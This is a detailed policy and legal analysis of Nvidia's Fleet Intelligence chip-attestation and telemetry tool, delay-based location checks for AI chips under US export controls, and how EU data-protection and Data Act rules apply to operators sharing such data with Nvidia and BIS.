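The phrase "non-US neocloud" seems to leave out many data centres abroad, such as one that Microsoft or a US neocloud runs in Frankfurt, or a German bank's own. The two operators used as examples in this report both rent chips to tenants and neither is American, so Nvidia would probably count them as non-US neoclouds. A telephone company that rents out a few hundred chips as a sideline would have to ask Nvidia whether it counts.

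Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence already monitors more than 100,000 data centre chips, fifty times as many as the operator in the example has. That figure does not show how many of the chips are outside the United States. The early users Nvidia names include Lambda, a US company.

The requirement is consistent with Nvidia's December 2025 denial, because the operator installs the software and the chip contains no tracker. Tom's Hardware reported at the launch that Nvidia could not switch off a chip even if it discovered the chip in China. But Nvidia can refuse to sell the operator more chips, which may be enough of a threat to a growing cloud company. Martin quotes an executive of International Computer Concepts, a US reseller with a hub in Malaysia, who would promise to implement the tool if that helped customers get approval for chips. Some data centres may therefore first encounter the requirement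 in a reseller's contract.

### The key, the challenge and the signed reply

Suppose the Frankfurt operator rents the hospital a server with Blackwell chips, and Fleet Intelligence runs its daily integrity check on one of them. The check relies on a secret key that stays inside the chip, which Nvidia calls the foundation of the attestation chain. Nvidia certifies the matching public key so that a recipient can tell a real Nvidia chip from an imitation. At this stage, no data leaves Frankfurt.

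Next, a software agent on the server obtains the challenge, a random number (nonce) for the chip to sign. According to Nvidia's *Usage*, the agent stores an address for requesting nonces when the operator enrols the server. The nonce contains nothing about the operator or the hospital, but the request shows Nvidia that a server at a particular internet address was running at that moment.

The agent then collects what Nvidia calls "evidence", a set of measurements of the chip's state. A firmware measurement acts as a fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code. The chip signs the evidence, and the agent sends it over an encrypted connection to the Nvidia Remote Attestation Service. The service compares the measurements with reference values that Nvidia produced when it built the firmware, and sends a "pass" or "fail" result to Fleet Intelligence.

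Nvidia can infer from this exchange which chip replied, roughly when, and whether it was running approved firmware. The signed evidence doesn't show who was renting the chip or what program was running, so it looks the same after the bank takes over the server from the hospital.

In confidential computing, customers use attestation to protect their data from the operator, typically just once, before a program receives its secrets. A single check at installation would be of little use for export control, because someone could move the chip afterward. Fleet Intelligence repeats the check daily or whenever the operator asks.

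Fleet Intelligence monitors the example operators' 2,000 H100s but cannot attest them, because Nvidia supports its attestation only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin generation. H100s can attest in other settings. Intel, for example, lists the model as supported by its own attestation service. Under Fleet Intelligence, though, an H100's serial number reaches Nvidia as an ordinary software reading, without the chip's signature. An auditor should trust such a reading less than a signed one, even if both appear on the same dashboard.

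### What the agent collects, and how far the operator controls it

The agent also sends much more than attestation evidence. It runs on each server, reads data from the chips and the operating system, and keeps recent readings in a database on the machine. These readings stay in Germany or Saudi Arabia until the agent exports them. Nvidia has published the agent's source code, so operators can check what it does. Nvidia (2026) describes the agent as read-only and says it uses less than 1 per cent of the server's processor capacity.

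Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale* divides the data into two groups. The agent collects "machine metadata" once, or when something changes. These include:

- the serial number and unique identifier of each chip, and its model, memory and firmware version;
- the server's hostname, its public and private internet addresses and the hardware addresses of its network cards;
- the processor, operating system, drivers and disks, including disk serial numbers and the space in use;
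- the time of the last restart.

The second group, "telemetry metrics", consists of repeated readings of temperature, power, clock speed, memory in use, errors, and how much of the time different parts of the chip are busy. The agent also measures traffic over NVLink, the fast connection between Nvidia chips.

The metadata have no field for a customer's name, but a hostname is free text, so an operator that calls a machine "hospital-gpu-07" will send that name to Nvidia. Labels for groups of machines carry the same risk, and the dashboard has a "point of contact" label that could contain an employee's name. An operator can avoid much of this risk by giving servers neutral names before it enrols them. It cannot change the chips' serial numbers, which are useful to BIS because they are permanent.

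In principle, the operator keeps considerable control. It installs the agent, enrols each server with a token and can disable individual monitoring components. It can also "unenrol" a server, which deletes the credentials and stops the agent from sending data to Nvidia. Nvidia's *Architecture* describes remote export as an optional output, alongside local ones. The agent can also send its readings to other compatible systems, so a German operator could monitor its chips from a server in Frankfurt without using Nvidia's cloud.

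An operator subject to the new requirement could still use these commands, but might face consequences. The agent regularly signals that it is running, and the dashboard shows when Nvidia last received a signal. If 200 servers stopped sending it, Nvidia could notice within a day. The cause might be a network fault or planned maintenance, but the operator would have to explain it. It is unclear from accounts of the announcement whether an operator may turn off the power and utilization readings and send only the data that identifies and locates the chips. That is probably the most important question for an operator worried about local law to ask Nvidia.

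### Storage in Nvidia's cloud

The agent sends its readings to a portal on NGC, Nvidia's cloud platform. A newly enrolled server normally appears there within one to five minutes, according to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*. The guide does not name the country where Nvidia stores the data. An operator subject to a data localization law would need the storage location in writing, and until then it would be safer to assume that the readings leave the country.

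Nvidia's *Settings* gives a default retention period of 365 days, which the operator can change. A shorter period reduces the data that Nvidia could later disclose, but it also removes history that the operator might want in its own defence. Under the default, an operator facing an inquiry into events two years earlier would need reports that it had downloaded at the time.

The retention setting may not cover everything Nvidia learns from the fleet. Nvidia says it will continuously gather anonymous signals about faults and errors across its customers' machines to build models that predict failures. Because this use serves Nvidia's own purpose, an operator that tells its customers "we share data only for export compliance" would be giving an incomplete account.

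The dashboard sorts servers into "compute zones", which usually correspond to a building, a state or a country. In current versions the operator can set a server's zone with a command when enrolling the machine, so a label such as "Frankfurt" is only the operator's claim about where the server is. The server's public internet address is somewhat better evidence of its location, and the reply times described in the press reports are better still.

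An inventory can be wrong even when no one has falsified it. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* release notes record a bug that produced duplicate serial numbers for GB200 chips, and another that stopped a server from sending its initial inventory if the software could not detect one of its chips. Nvidia has fixed both, but an auditor who relied on the count before then might have looked for chips that were not missing.

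### What BIS would receive

The available accounts suggest that BIS receives data through audits, and none describes a live feed. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that Fleet Intelligence verifies the identity and location of Nvidia's products "for audits" by BIS. Nvidia's user guide describes no automatic transfer to any government. The announcement does not rule out such a transfer in the future, and an individual export licence could require more.

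An audit could obtain the data in at least two ways. In the first, BIS asks the operator to run an inventory report for the relevant dates and sites and send it. The operator can download the report as a spreadsheet, which anyone could edit afterwards. Since version 1.5, the operator can instead request a PDF with Nvidia's digital signature. The signature lets BIS detect any later change to the document, but it does not prove that the contents are true. A signed list of H100s still relies on serial numbers that the chips themselves did not sign.

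BIS could also ask Nvidia for the data, since Nvidia is a US company that holds it and depends on BIS for export licences. The operator might then learn of the disclosure late or not at all, so it would benefit from asking Nvidia to promise to notify it of any such request. The operator's ability to use Fleet Intelligence may also depend on whether its own country's law treats sending data to Nvidia as a disclosure to BIS.

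A third route is possible, though no source reports that BIS uses it. Nvidia's *Cross-Organizational Data Sharing* explains how an operator can give another organization access to its fleet data, with a "Viewer" role for groups other than cloud providers. Nvidia designed the feature for technical support, but in principle an operator could also use it to give an auditor access. The operator would at least still decide whether to share the data.

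With the inventory, BIS could compare serial numbers and quantities with an exporter's sales records and find chips that had disappeared or turned up at the wrong company. BIS would still not know who had rented the chips. If it asked for the full dashboard, it would also get the operator's utilization history. In addition to using the software, Nvidia plans to keep visiting customers' sites after shipment.

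### Delay-based location checks

Serial numbers show which chips an operator has, but not where they are. According to EconoTimes, Fleet Intelligence combines server telemetry with communication delays to assess whether chips are at authorized locations. The maximum distance between a chip and a landmark server is the signal's speed times the round-trip time, divided by two. Light in optical fibre travels at about 200,000 km per second, so a round trip of 1 millisecond puts the chip within 100 km of the server.

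For the Frankfurt operator, a 1-millisecond reply to a landmark in the city would be enough to show that the chip was in Germany. After a 2-millisecond reply, the chip could be up to 200 km away, which includes parts of France and Luxembourg. That hardly matters for US export controls, since all three countries are far from China. A chip in Beijing, about 6,600 km from Riyadh, would need at least about 66 milliseconds to answer a landmark there over fibre, so a 3-millisecond reply would show that the chip that signed it is not in China.

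A slow reply proves much less, because an answer after 80 milliseconds could come from a chip in Beijing or from one in Riyadh behind a congested network. Indirect cable routes and routers also add delay, so the checker can repeat the test and keep the shortest time. If replies to two landmarks show that the chip is within 300 km of one city and 200 km of another, it lies where circles of those radii around the cities overlap.

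The measured delay also includes the time the chip takes to sign. If the signal travels for 1 millisecond and the chip takes another 5 to sign, the uncorrected formula gives a limit of 600 km instead of 100. The checker can subtract the signing time, but only if the chip's shortest possible signing time is known. Subtracting too much makes the chip appear closer than it is.

The signature matters as much as the reply time, because without it a fast reply shows only that some computer is near the landmark. This is another reason Nvidia's approach is weaker for the example operators' H100s, which do not sign their replies in Fleet Intelligence. Determined smugglers can deceive even well-designed checks, so a good result should reduce suspicion but not eliminate it.

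Location verification is also limited in accuracy, to about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to a figure that Voltgrid News attributes to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. A signal takes about a third of a millisecond to travel that distance and back over fibre. This accuracy is enough to tell Frankfurt from Shanghai, but not to distinguish between data centres in the same city. BIS authorizes validated data centres by site, so a reply-time check could not confirm that the Riyadh operator's chips were in the right building. Near a border, the check may not even establish which country a chip is in. Parts of Singapore and the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru are less than 32 km apart, and moving a chip from one to the other is a reexport under US rules.

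### CSET's study of costs and limits

In CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen assess whether location checks are worth requiring. They compare the methods on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. They favour a central system of "ping-based" checks, which measure reply times, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. They rate this combination above inventory software, video inspections, other kinds of geolocation and schemes in which operators post chips back for examination.

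The researchers describe the cost as "feasible but non-trivial". They consider reply-time checks more cost-effective than inspections, increasingly so as the number of chips grows, because a landmark can test many chips while an inspector has to travel to each site. Avellar and Grunewald also expect a relatively low cost, since the method uses attestation capabilities that chips already have. Fleet Intelligence is free and puts little load on an operator's servers, so most of the operator's costs would probably come from legal review and explaining false alarms.

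The two groups differ more about how well the checks would work. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method highly but class it as novel because nobody yet uses it to verify compliance with export controls. CSET's researchers expect it to generate leads and raise smugglers' costs, but warn of "significant shortcomings" that have received too little attention. The groups disagree partly because Avellar and Grunewald count a mechanism as useful if it makes evasion more expensive, even when smugglers can still get round it. CSET's more cautious view seems the better guide for an operator, because the result of a check may lead to an accusation. Neither group would treat a failed check as proof, and both want an inspection or other inquiry to follow.

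The public system that CSET recommends also differs from Nvidia's programme. CSET proposes that BIS first let each responsible company choose its own method, and decide only after a test period whether to require a particular one. It wants one body, which could be BIS, the chip designers or trusted third parties, to know where every chip should be, even after several resales. But to avoid conflicts of interest, it recommends that a third party certified by BIS, not the chip company, operate the landmarks and the servers that receive the results.

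With Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia makes and sells the chips, runs the attestation service and stores the results. Nvidia has a reason to find smuggling because its export licences are at stake, but it may not want to look too hard because it earns revenue from chips that are later diverted. Foreign operators may worry that Nvidia will share too much with Washington to protect itself. An independent body might reassure both US officials and foreign operators, although an operator's own government might care more about which country that body was in.

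### Location data and fleet telemetry

To check where a chip is, Nvidia needs to know which chip is replying and how quickly, but not the chip's temperature or workload. Fleet Intelligence collects all of this data because Nvidia designed it to keep fleets healthy. The table separates the data by purpose.

| Data | What a recipient could learn | Use in a location check |
|---|---|---|
| Signed evidence (Blackwell and Vera Rubin) | Which chip replied, and whether its firmware is approved | Essential for a reliable check |
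| Reply times | The greatest possible distance from each landmark | Essential |
| Chip serial numbers | The size of the inventory and changes in it | Needed to match chips with sales records |
| Public internet address | Approximate location and network provider | Helpful but weaker |
| Hostnames and private addresses | The layout of the network, sometimes a tenant's name | None |
| Utilization, memory in use and power | When each chip is busy, and how busy | None |
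| NVLink traffic and activity of the chip's computing units | Whether chips are working together, and on what type of arithmetic | None |
| Errors and temperatures | Failing equipment and cooling problems | None |

From a location report, Nvidia would learn that the operator had 2,000 chips near Frankfurt yesterday and still has them today. That covers the first two of the five report items (chip identity, count and location). Utilization data relate to the fourth, the compute used by each customer. If the hospital always has the same 50 servers, a year of readings from those servers is a fairly complete record of its use. Nvidia would not know that the tenant was a hospital, but someone who obtained both the readings and the operator's customer list could link the readings to the hospital.

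Nvidia recommends the cumulative energy reading for "understanding which workloads or tenants consume the most power over time". It says one measure of computing activity helps engineers study the training and running of models in common number formats, and another is useful for models that use compressed, lower-precision numbers. These readings don't contain patient files or the bank's code, but together they can hint at the kind of work a customer is doing, which is mainly a problem for customer confidentiality.

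The data also contains the operator's own secrets. Low utilization over several months suggests unsold capacity, which would be useful information for a supplier negotiating the next order. Some operators may also see Nvidia as a competitor because it runs a cloud service, DGX Cloud. Error counts could reveal poor cooling at a site or an unreliable batch of servers. BIS would have little interest in these details unless they helped explain missing chips.

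An operator concerned about local law or a customer contract should try to limit the data it exports to identity and location. The agent's design allows some selection. Nvidia will make a commercial decision about what to accept from a neocloud that has to use the tool, and an operator with a large order is more likely to influence that decision than one with a few hundred chips.

### Clusters with no outside connection

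Some government and defence buyers require "air-gapped" clusters, which have no connection to outside networks, to make it harder for intruders to get in and for data to get out. Such a cluster cannot use the channel described here, whatever its settings. The agent could not fetch a nonce from Nvidia or send evidence to the attestation service, and a landmark could not time its replies because none would arrive.

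Fleet Intelligence has an offline mode, in which the agent writes its readings to a file on the server. Staff could check the file for anything secret and then carry it out on a storage device. The file would list the chips and their condition, but it would not have passed through Nvidia's attestation service, and a delay of days could not be used to estimate how far away the chips are. BIS would have to trust the staff who produced the file. A verifier inside the facility could check attestations there, which might restore part of the evidence, but this design differs from the service Nvidia now offers.

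The two demands could conflict for a neocloud. Suppose the Frankfurt operator hosts 300 chips for a defence ministry in a separate, disconnected hall. Nvidia requires Fleet Intelligence, but the ministry's contract forbids any outbound connection. Neither IANS nor Martin mentions an exemption for such systems, and the operator would have to negotiate one before signing either contract.

Under the Chip Security Act as the House committee approved it, Commerce could accept on-site audits in place of location signals, though audits are slower and more expensive. In the ministry's hall, an inspector would compare serial numbers with the shipping records and test some of the machines to make sure they work. Avellar and Grunewald classify on-site inspections as highly effective but invasive, and a defence ministry may be even less willing to admit a US official than to connect a cable.

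## European Union law on handing data to a foreign authority

The operator in Frankfurt may have to send data to two American recipients. Nvidia will want readings from Fleet Intelligence, and BIS will want a licence application if the operator keeps renting 800 chips to the software company with a Hong Kong parent. The EU rules differ depending on whether the recipient is a company or a government agency, and on whether the data is about people.

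Which EU law applies depends first on whether the data is personal. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data. For non-personal data, the main restriction is Article 32 of the Data Act, which limits foreign governments' access to data that cloud providers hold in the EU.

### Which report items are personal data

The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person (a human being, not a company). A person is identifiable if someone could single them out by means "reasonably likely to be used", including by combining the data with information held elsewhere. Nationality and residence don't matter, so a director in Hong Kong whose name the Frankfurt operator keeps on file has the same protection as a German one.

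A company's name is therefore not personal data unless it identifies a person, as the name of a one-person firm may. The directors and shareholders of the Hong Kong parent are people, so their names are personal data even if they appear in a public company register. The clearest case of personal data is information about a named remote user, such as the hospital researcher whose account started a training job.

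A chip's serial number identifies only the chip, but the operator's allocation records might show that one researcher had sole use of that chip for a month. In a 2023 case about vehicle identification numbers, the Court of Justice held that such a number is personal data for anyone who can reasonably link it to a person. By analogy, a list of 2,000 chip serial numbers is probably not personal data for Nvidia or BIS if neither can link the chips to individual users.

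#### EDPS v SRB

The court considered this question further in September 2025, in a case about the failed Spanish bank Banco Popular Español. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from the bank's former shareholders and creditors. It passed some of the comments to the accounting firm Deloitte in "pseudonymised" form, with codes in place of names. Several people complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, that the SRB had not told them it would share the comments with Deloitte.

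The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) that pseudonymised data may not be personal data for a recipient who cannot identify the people concerned. But the Single Resolution Board, which sent the data to Deloitte, could identify them, so it had to tell them beforehand that Deloitte might receive their data, even if Deloitte could not identify them. The court also held that a personal opinion necessarily relates to its author. A note that a researcher attaches to a computing job may therefore be personal data too.

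The case concerned the data protection regulation for EU institutions, but that regulation and the GDPR define personal data and pseudonymisation identically. Baker Botts, in *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation*, therefore expects the ruling to carry direct weight for private companies.

The operator might replace the researcher's name with "user 4417" in a usage log before sending the log to Nvidia. Nvidia has no key linking the number to the name, so the log may not be personal data for Nvidia. It is still personal data for the operator, which should tell the researcher that Nvidia will receive it.

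The same log might be personal data for BIS even if it is not for Nvidia. In 2016 the Court of Justice held that an IP address can be personal data for a website operator that has legal means of finding out whose it is. If a licence condition lets BIS inspect the Frankfurt operator's records, BIS may have a comparable way to identify user 4417. No court has applied either ruling to export controls.

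It is also unclear whether the GDPR's rules on international transfers apply to coded data that the recipient cannot decode. Mondaq's *EDPB Publishes Final Guidelines on Cross Border Transfer of Personal Data* gives three conditions for a transfer: the exporter is subject to the GDPR, it makes personal data available to another party, and that party is outside the EU. Kennedys' *What a key CJEU data ruling means for cross-border transfers* interprets the 2025 judgment to mean that whether data is personal depends on what the recipient can identify, which suggests that sending coded data might not be a transfer. However, the log is personal data for the operator when it leaves Frankfurt. Until a court decides this, it is safer to assume that the transfer rules apply.

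### Whether a US export rule can justify sending personal data

The GDPR requires the operator to have a legal basis under Article 6 for disclosing the data and a separate ground under Chapter V for sending it outside the EU.

#### The legal basis

One legal basis for processing personal data is compliance with a legal obligation, but the obligation has to come from EU law or the law of a member state. A BIS regulation therefore does not qualify, even if ignoring it carries a heavy US penalty.

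The operator's best alternative is "legitimate interests", which requires it to weigh its reasons for disclosure against the interests of the people concerned. It has an obvious interest in obtaining a licence, and giving BIS a director's name and job title is not very intrusive. Sending a year of activity records for individual hospital staff would be much harder to defend, since the staff have nothing to do with the software company.

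In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court of Justice held that a company cannot rely on legitimate interests to collect and store data preventively for the police if this is unrelated to its own business. A licence application is closely related to a data centre's business, but storing every user's activity for years in case BIS asks for it is more like what the court rejected.

#### Article 48 and foreign demands

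Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign court judgment or agency decision that requires a company to hand over personal data is enforceable only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. The United States has such treaties with the EU and Germany, but they concern criminal cases, not routine export licensing.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, settled its interpretation of Article 48 in *Guidelines 02/2024 on Article 48 GDPR* (2025). According to The National Law Review's *EDPB Finalizes Guidelines on Data Transfers to Third Country Authorities*, the guidelines confirm that EU countries cannot automatically recognize or enforce a foreign authority's decision. A demand from BIS therefore does not by itself justify handing over data.

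Article 48 leaves the other grounds for transfer in Chapter V available, so the operator may still send the data without a treaty if it has a legal basis and one of those grounds. The usual grounds are a decision by the European Commission that the destination protects data adequately, or safeguards such as the Commission's standard contractual clauses. BIS can't join the adequacy scheme for US companies, and it is unlikely to sign a contract designed mainly for private parties. The operator would therefore probably have to rely on one of the exceptions in Article 49.

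#### The Article 49 exceptions

Five of the exceptions might help with a BIS application:

- **Explicit consent.** The Hong Kong directors could agree to the disclosure once they know the risks. This is practical for four directors, but less so for employees, who may feel unable to refuse their employer.
- **Important public interest.** EU or national law has to recognize the interest, so US national security is not enough. The operator could point out that the EU also controls exports of sensitive technology, but a shared aim is weaker than a law that calls for the disclosure.
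- **Legal claims.** The EDPB's 2018 guidelines on Article 49 accept that this exception may cover formal procedures before foreign agencies, and give the example of a company seeking approval for a merger.
- **Public registers.** This covers information from registers that EU or national law opens to the public, such as the German commercial register, but not a register in Hong Kong.
- **Compelling legitimate interests.** This is a last resort for a transfer that is not repeated and affects few people. The operator must inform both the data protection authority and the people concerned.

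The merger example is probably the most useful to the operator. Like a merging company, an operator applying for a licence would start a formal procedure with an agency and submit the information it requires. A licence application is not obviously a "legal claim", though, and no regulator appears to have ruled on one. Under the same guidelines, the mere possibility of future proceedings does not justify a transfer, so they would give little support to a standing arrangement under which BIS received the names of all users every six months.

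A company that breaks the transfer rules can be fined up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The operator can avoid most of this risk by leaving information about individuals out of its licence application. The licence requirement depends on where the tenant's ultimate parent has its headquarters, which the operator can state without naming a director. It would need an exception to the transfer rules only if BIS insisted on names.

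### Sending personal data to Nvidia

Article 48 doesn't apply when Nvidia asks for data under its own commercial programme, because Nvidia is not a foreign authority. The operator still needs a legal basis and a ground for transfer if any of the data is personal. With Fleet Intelligence, the personal data would mainly be people's names in labels and hostnames, and the operator can leave those names out.

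If some personal data remains, the operator may be able to rely on the EU-US Data Privacy Framework. US companies certify that they will follow a set of privacy principles, and the European Commission treats personal data sent to certified companies as adequately protected. The Commission's decision took effect in July 2023. The EU's General Court upheld it in September 2025 against a challenge by the French politician Philippe Latombe, who then appealed to the Court of Justice. The framework remains usable unless that court annuls the decision or the Commission withdraws it. The operator should check that Nvidia's certification is current and covers the data in question.

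The EU's Court of Justice struck down two earlier EU-US data transfer arrangements, in 2015 and 2020, so many companies also sign standard contractual clauses. These require the recipient to review whether a government's demand for data is lawful and, where the law allows, to notify the data exporter of the demand. The principles of the current EU-US Data Privacy Framework permit disclosures for national security and law enforcement. The operator might therefore prefer the clauses even while the framework is valid, although they protect only personal data and would not cover a list of chips.

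A German subsidiary of a US company would still face the problem. If BIS asked the parent for the names of users in Frankfurt, and the subsidiary sent them to the parent, that would normally be a transfer to a separate company outside the EU. The subsidiary would need its own justification for sending them.

### Article 32 of the Data Act

Most of the data BIS wants is not personal, so the GDPR is often not the main obstacle. The European Union's *Data Act* (2023), which has applied since September 2025, has a chapter on foreign governments' access to non-personal data. Article 32 binds "providers of data processing services", which broadly means cloud companies, so it doesn't cover a bank that runs chips only for itself. The Frankfurt operator is probably covered because it rents computing power to customers. However, an operator that leases a fixed set of servers to one tenant for five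 years might argue that it isn't providing a cloud service.

The article requires a provider to take "all adequate technical, organisational and legal measures" to prevent foreign government access that would conflict with EU or national law. The Act's recitals mention encryption, frequent audits, certification schemes and changes to company policy. Article 28 also requires the provider to describe its measures on its website, state there which jurisdiction its infrastructure is subject to, and list the website in its contracts. A customer could compare this description with what the operator sends to Nvidia and BIS.

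#### What counts as a conflict

Article 32 of the Data Act forbids only some disclosures. In *International governmental access to data*, the Bundesnetzagentur, the German agency that handles questions about the Act, lists intellectual property, business secrets and the risk of re-identifying people as possible sources of conflict. National security and defence interests can also be reasons to refuse.

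Telling BIS the model and number of the operator's chips is unlikely to conflict with any of these rules. Disclosing the software company's name might conflict with them if its use of the data centre is a business secret. Disclosing a detailed account of the bank's trading model almost certainly would, since the bank has good commercial reasons to keep the model secret.

It is also unclear, and no court has decided, whether the article protects the operator's own inventory or only its customers' data. The wording covers non-personal data held in the EU, which would include the inventory. But the operator must notify a customer when a foreign authority seeks access to that customer's data, which suggests that legislators were mainly thinking of customers.

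#### The conditions for complying

A foreign decision that requires a provider to hand over non-personal data is enforceable only if it is based on an international agreement. Without one, a provider that risks breaking EU or national law by complying may hand over the data only if the foreign legal system meets all of these conditions:

1. It requires the authority to give reasons, explain why its demand is proportionate and make the demand specific, for instance by linking it to certain suspects or violations.
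2. A competent court can review the provider's reasoned objection.
3. That court has the power to take into account the interests that EU or national law protects.

A BIS demand for the records of a named company suspected of smuggling might meet the first condition. A general rule requiring every data centre to report every customer would be less likely to meet it, because it would cover customers such as hospitals and banks that are not suspected of smuggling.

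The second condition may be the hardest to meet. The US Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts BIS's export-control functions from the statute that normally governs court review of agency decisions. Companies can still bring constitutional claims and perhaps argue that BIS exceeded its powers. Whether this limited review is enough for Article 32 is untested, and there is reason to doubt it.

The regulation and the German agency's explanation differ slightly on when these conditions apply. Article 32 applies them where compliance "would risk" a conflict with EU or national law. The Bundesnetzagentur writes that, without an agreement, a provider can share data only if there is no conflict and the foreign legal system also has certain safeguards. On this stricter reading, even a chip count that posed no risk of conflict might have to wait for an assessment of US court procedure. The regulation's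 wording should prevail, but an operator in Germany would do well to ask the agency before relying on it.

#### Requests, applications and deadlines

These conditions apply to a decision "requiring" the provider to give access. Article 32 would clearly be relevant if BIS demanded the operator's customer records in an investigation. Its relevance to a licence application is less clear. The operator could argue that nobody has required it to disclose anything, because it applies on its own initiative, even if it would otherwise lose the right to serve the tenant. But its general duty to prevent access that conflicts with EU law would still apply, so it should not include another company's secrets in the application.

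An operator that receives a foreign demand may ask the relevant national authority whether the demand meets the conditions. If the authority doesn't reply within a month, or finds that the conditions are not met, the operator may refuse. The Bundesnetzagentur considers this opinion non-binding. But if the operator thinks the demand affects national security or defence, it must ask, and the agency considers the answer binding. This would apply to a request for an inventory that included a defence ministry's chips.

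If disclosure is lawful, the operator may provide only the minimum data that a reasonable reading of the request allows. It must also tell the customer before it complies, except where law enforcement requires secrecy. That exception might cover a smuggling investigation but would be hard to apply to a routine licence.

#### The gap for data sent through Nvidia

The Bundesnetzagentur states that Article 32 does not restrict data exchange between companies or cover data held outside the EU. The operator can therefore send chip serial numbers to Nvidia without meeting the conditions above. If Nvidia stores them in the United States and BIS obtains them there, Article 32 gives the operator little protection.

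One could object that the operator must take measures to prevent unlawful access while the data is still in the EU, and that sending it to a company that depends on BIS for licences defeats the purpose of that duty. The objection is strongest for sensitive usage data, where the operator can foresee both BIS's request and the harm to its customer. It is weak for serial numbers, because Nvidia already knows which chips it made. No regulator appears to have ruled on sending data this way. An operator could reduce the risk by keeping utilization readings in Frankfurt.

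### The Blocking Statute does not cover AI chips

The EU also has a Blocking Statute, *Council Regulation (EC) No 2271/96* (1996), which forbids European companies to comply with the foreign laws listed in its annex. According to the European Commission's *What is the blocking statute?*, the annex currently consists of US measures on Cuba and Iran. It doesn't include the Export Administration Regulations' controls on AI chips, so the statute doesn't stop the Frankfurt operator from complying with the remote-access rule.

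The annex includes two US defence authorization acts, for the fiscal years 1993 and 2012. If Congress passes the Chip Security Act as part of a new defence bill, the similar names could cause confusion, but the annex would not automatically cover the new act. The Commission would have to amend the annex to add it, as it did in 2018 after the United States restored sanctions on Iran.

An amendment is legally possible, and the Commission says the EU considers the extraterritorial effects of such foreign laws contrary to international law. But an amendment would force European operators to choose between violating EU law and losing access to American chips. The EU has also promised to cooperate with the United States on chip security, which makes an amendment less likely.

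A German operator should also check section 7 of Germany's Foreign Trade and Payments Ordinance, which forbids residents to make a declaration by which they take part in a boycott of another country. There are exceptions for sanctions that the UN, the EU or Germany has also imposed. A factual statement about who owns the software company is probably not a boycott declaration. A promise to an American supplier never to serve any Chinese company is closer to one, so the operator should have a lawyer read the wording before signing.

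### What European sovereign clouds promise

Cloud companies now sell "sovereign" services to European customers who worry about foreign control. The companies usually promise to keep customer content in the EU, and some promise the same for metadata, which is data about how a customer uses the service. For example, when Amazon announced its European Sovereign Cloud, it promised to keep the metadata that customers create, such as their user roles, permissions, resource labels and configurations, in the EU.

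The qualification "that customers create" matters for export controls because it excludes the serial number of a chip in Amazon's building and the chip's reply to a location check, neither of which the hospital created. A provider could therefore keep its promise about the hospital's labels and still report the chip to Nvidia. A usage record is harder to classify, because the hospital's work generates it but the provider's system measures it. A customer who cares about this should ask for a contract term that names hardware telemetry and usage records.

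US law can also apply to data stored in Europe if an American company controls it. In June 2025, Microsoft France's legal director told a French Senate inquiry under oath that Microsoft could not guarantee that it would never pass French citizens' data to US authorities without French approval. European ownership would remove this risk for the Frankfurt operator, but the operator would still depend on American chips and have to meet the conditions attached to them.

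#### The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act

EU legislators are considering official standards for sovereignty. The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), proposed on 3 June 2026, cannot become law until Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, agree on a text. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) still listed the proposal as legislation in progress on 18 November, and noted complaints, mostly from non-EU stakeholders, that it is discriminatory. Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026) reported that month on efforts in Parliament to reduce dependence on foreign cloud providers.

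The proposal would create four assurance levels for cloud services. According to Jones Day's *European Commission's Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* (2026), level 1 would require data localization, and level 4 would require full supply-chain transparency and no interference from non-EU countries. The levels would determine which services can compete for public-sector contracts. Jones Day reports that legislators aim to adopt the act in late 2027 and considers its core framework highly likely to pass.

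Member states would carry out risk assessments to decide which level each part of the public sector needs, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services*. The Commission could recognize some non-EU countries as eligible at level 3. Simmons & Simmons' *Outline on the proposal for the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* adds that the framework includes audits and a central repository of recognized services.

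If the hospital in Frankfurt is public, the proposal could eventually affect its choice of operator. An auditor might ask whether a mandatory connection to Nvidia's American cloud is foreign interference, particularly if Nvidia could withhold future chips from an operator that disconnects. A location report without usage data would be easier to accept, but it is unclear how the assurance levels would treat either arrangement. The private bank would be directly affected only if legislators extend the duties beyond the public sector, a possibility that Jones Day advises companies to monitor.

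### The EU's undertaking to align chip security

The EU has made political commitments that conflict with its sovereignty plans. In the European Commission's *Joint Statement* (2025), issued with the United States in August, the EU said that it intends to buy at least $40 billion of US AI chips and plans to work with Washington on matching US technology security requirements, to prevent technology leaks to "destinations of concern". The text published by the U.S. Department of Commerce adds that the United States will "endeavor to facilitate" such exports once the requirements are in place.

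The wording is cautious on both sides and does not mention telemetry, customer lists or reports to BIS. CEPA's *What the US-EU $40 Billion Chip Deal Means* notes that Washington promises only to try to facilitate exports after the EU has aligned its safeguards. It also expresses doubt that the EU can spend the full $40 billion by 2028 unless it gets a larger budget or counts purchases that member states make outside the EU's joint supercomputing programme.

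The statement does not give the Frankfurt operator a legal basis for sending anything. It is a declaration of intent, so it is unlikely to count as the international agreement that Article 48 of the GDPR or Article 32 of the Data Act requires. In June 2026 the Council adopted two regulations to carry out parts of the statement, but EUbusiness' *EU gives final approval to EU-US trade tariffs deal* (2026) describes them as implementing its tariff commitments. An EU regulation that required data centres to report chip locations would change the analysis considerably by giving the operator a legal obligation under EU law. It would still have to say whether the reports could go to BIS or only to a European authority.

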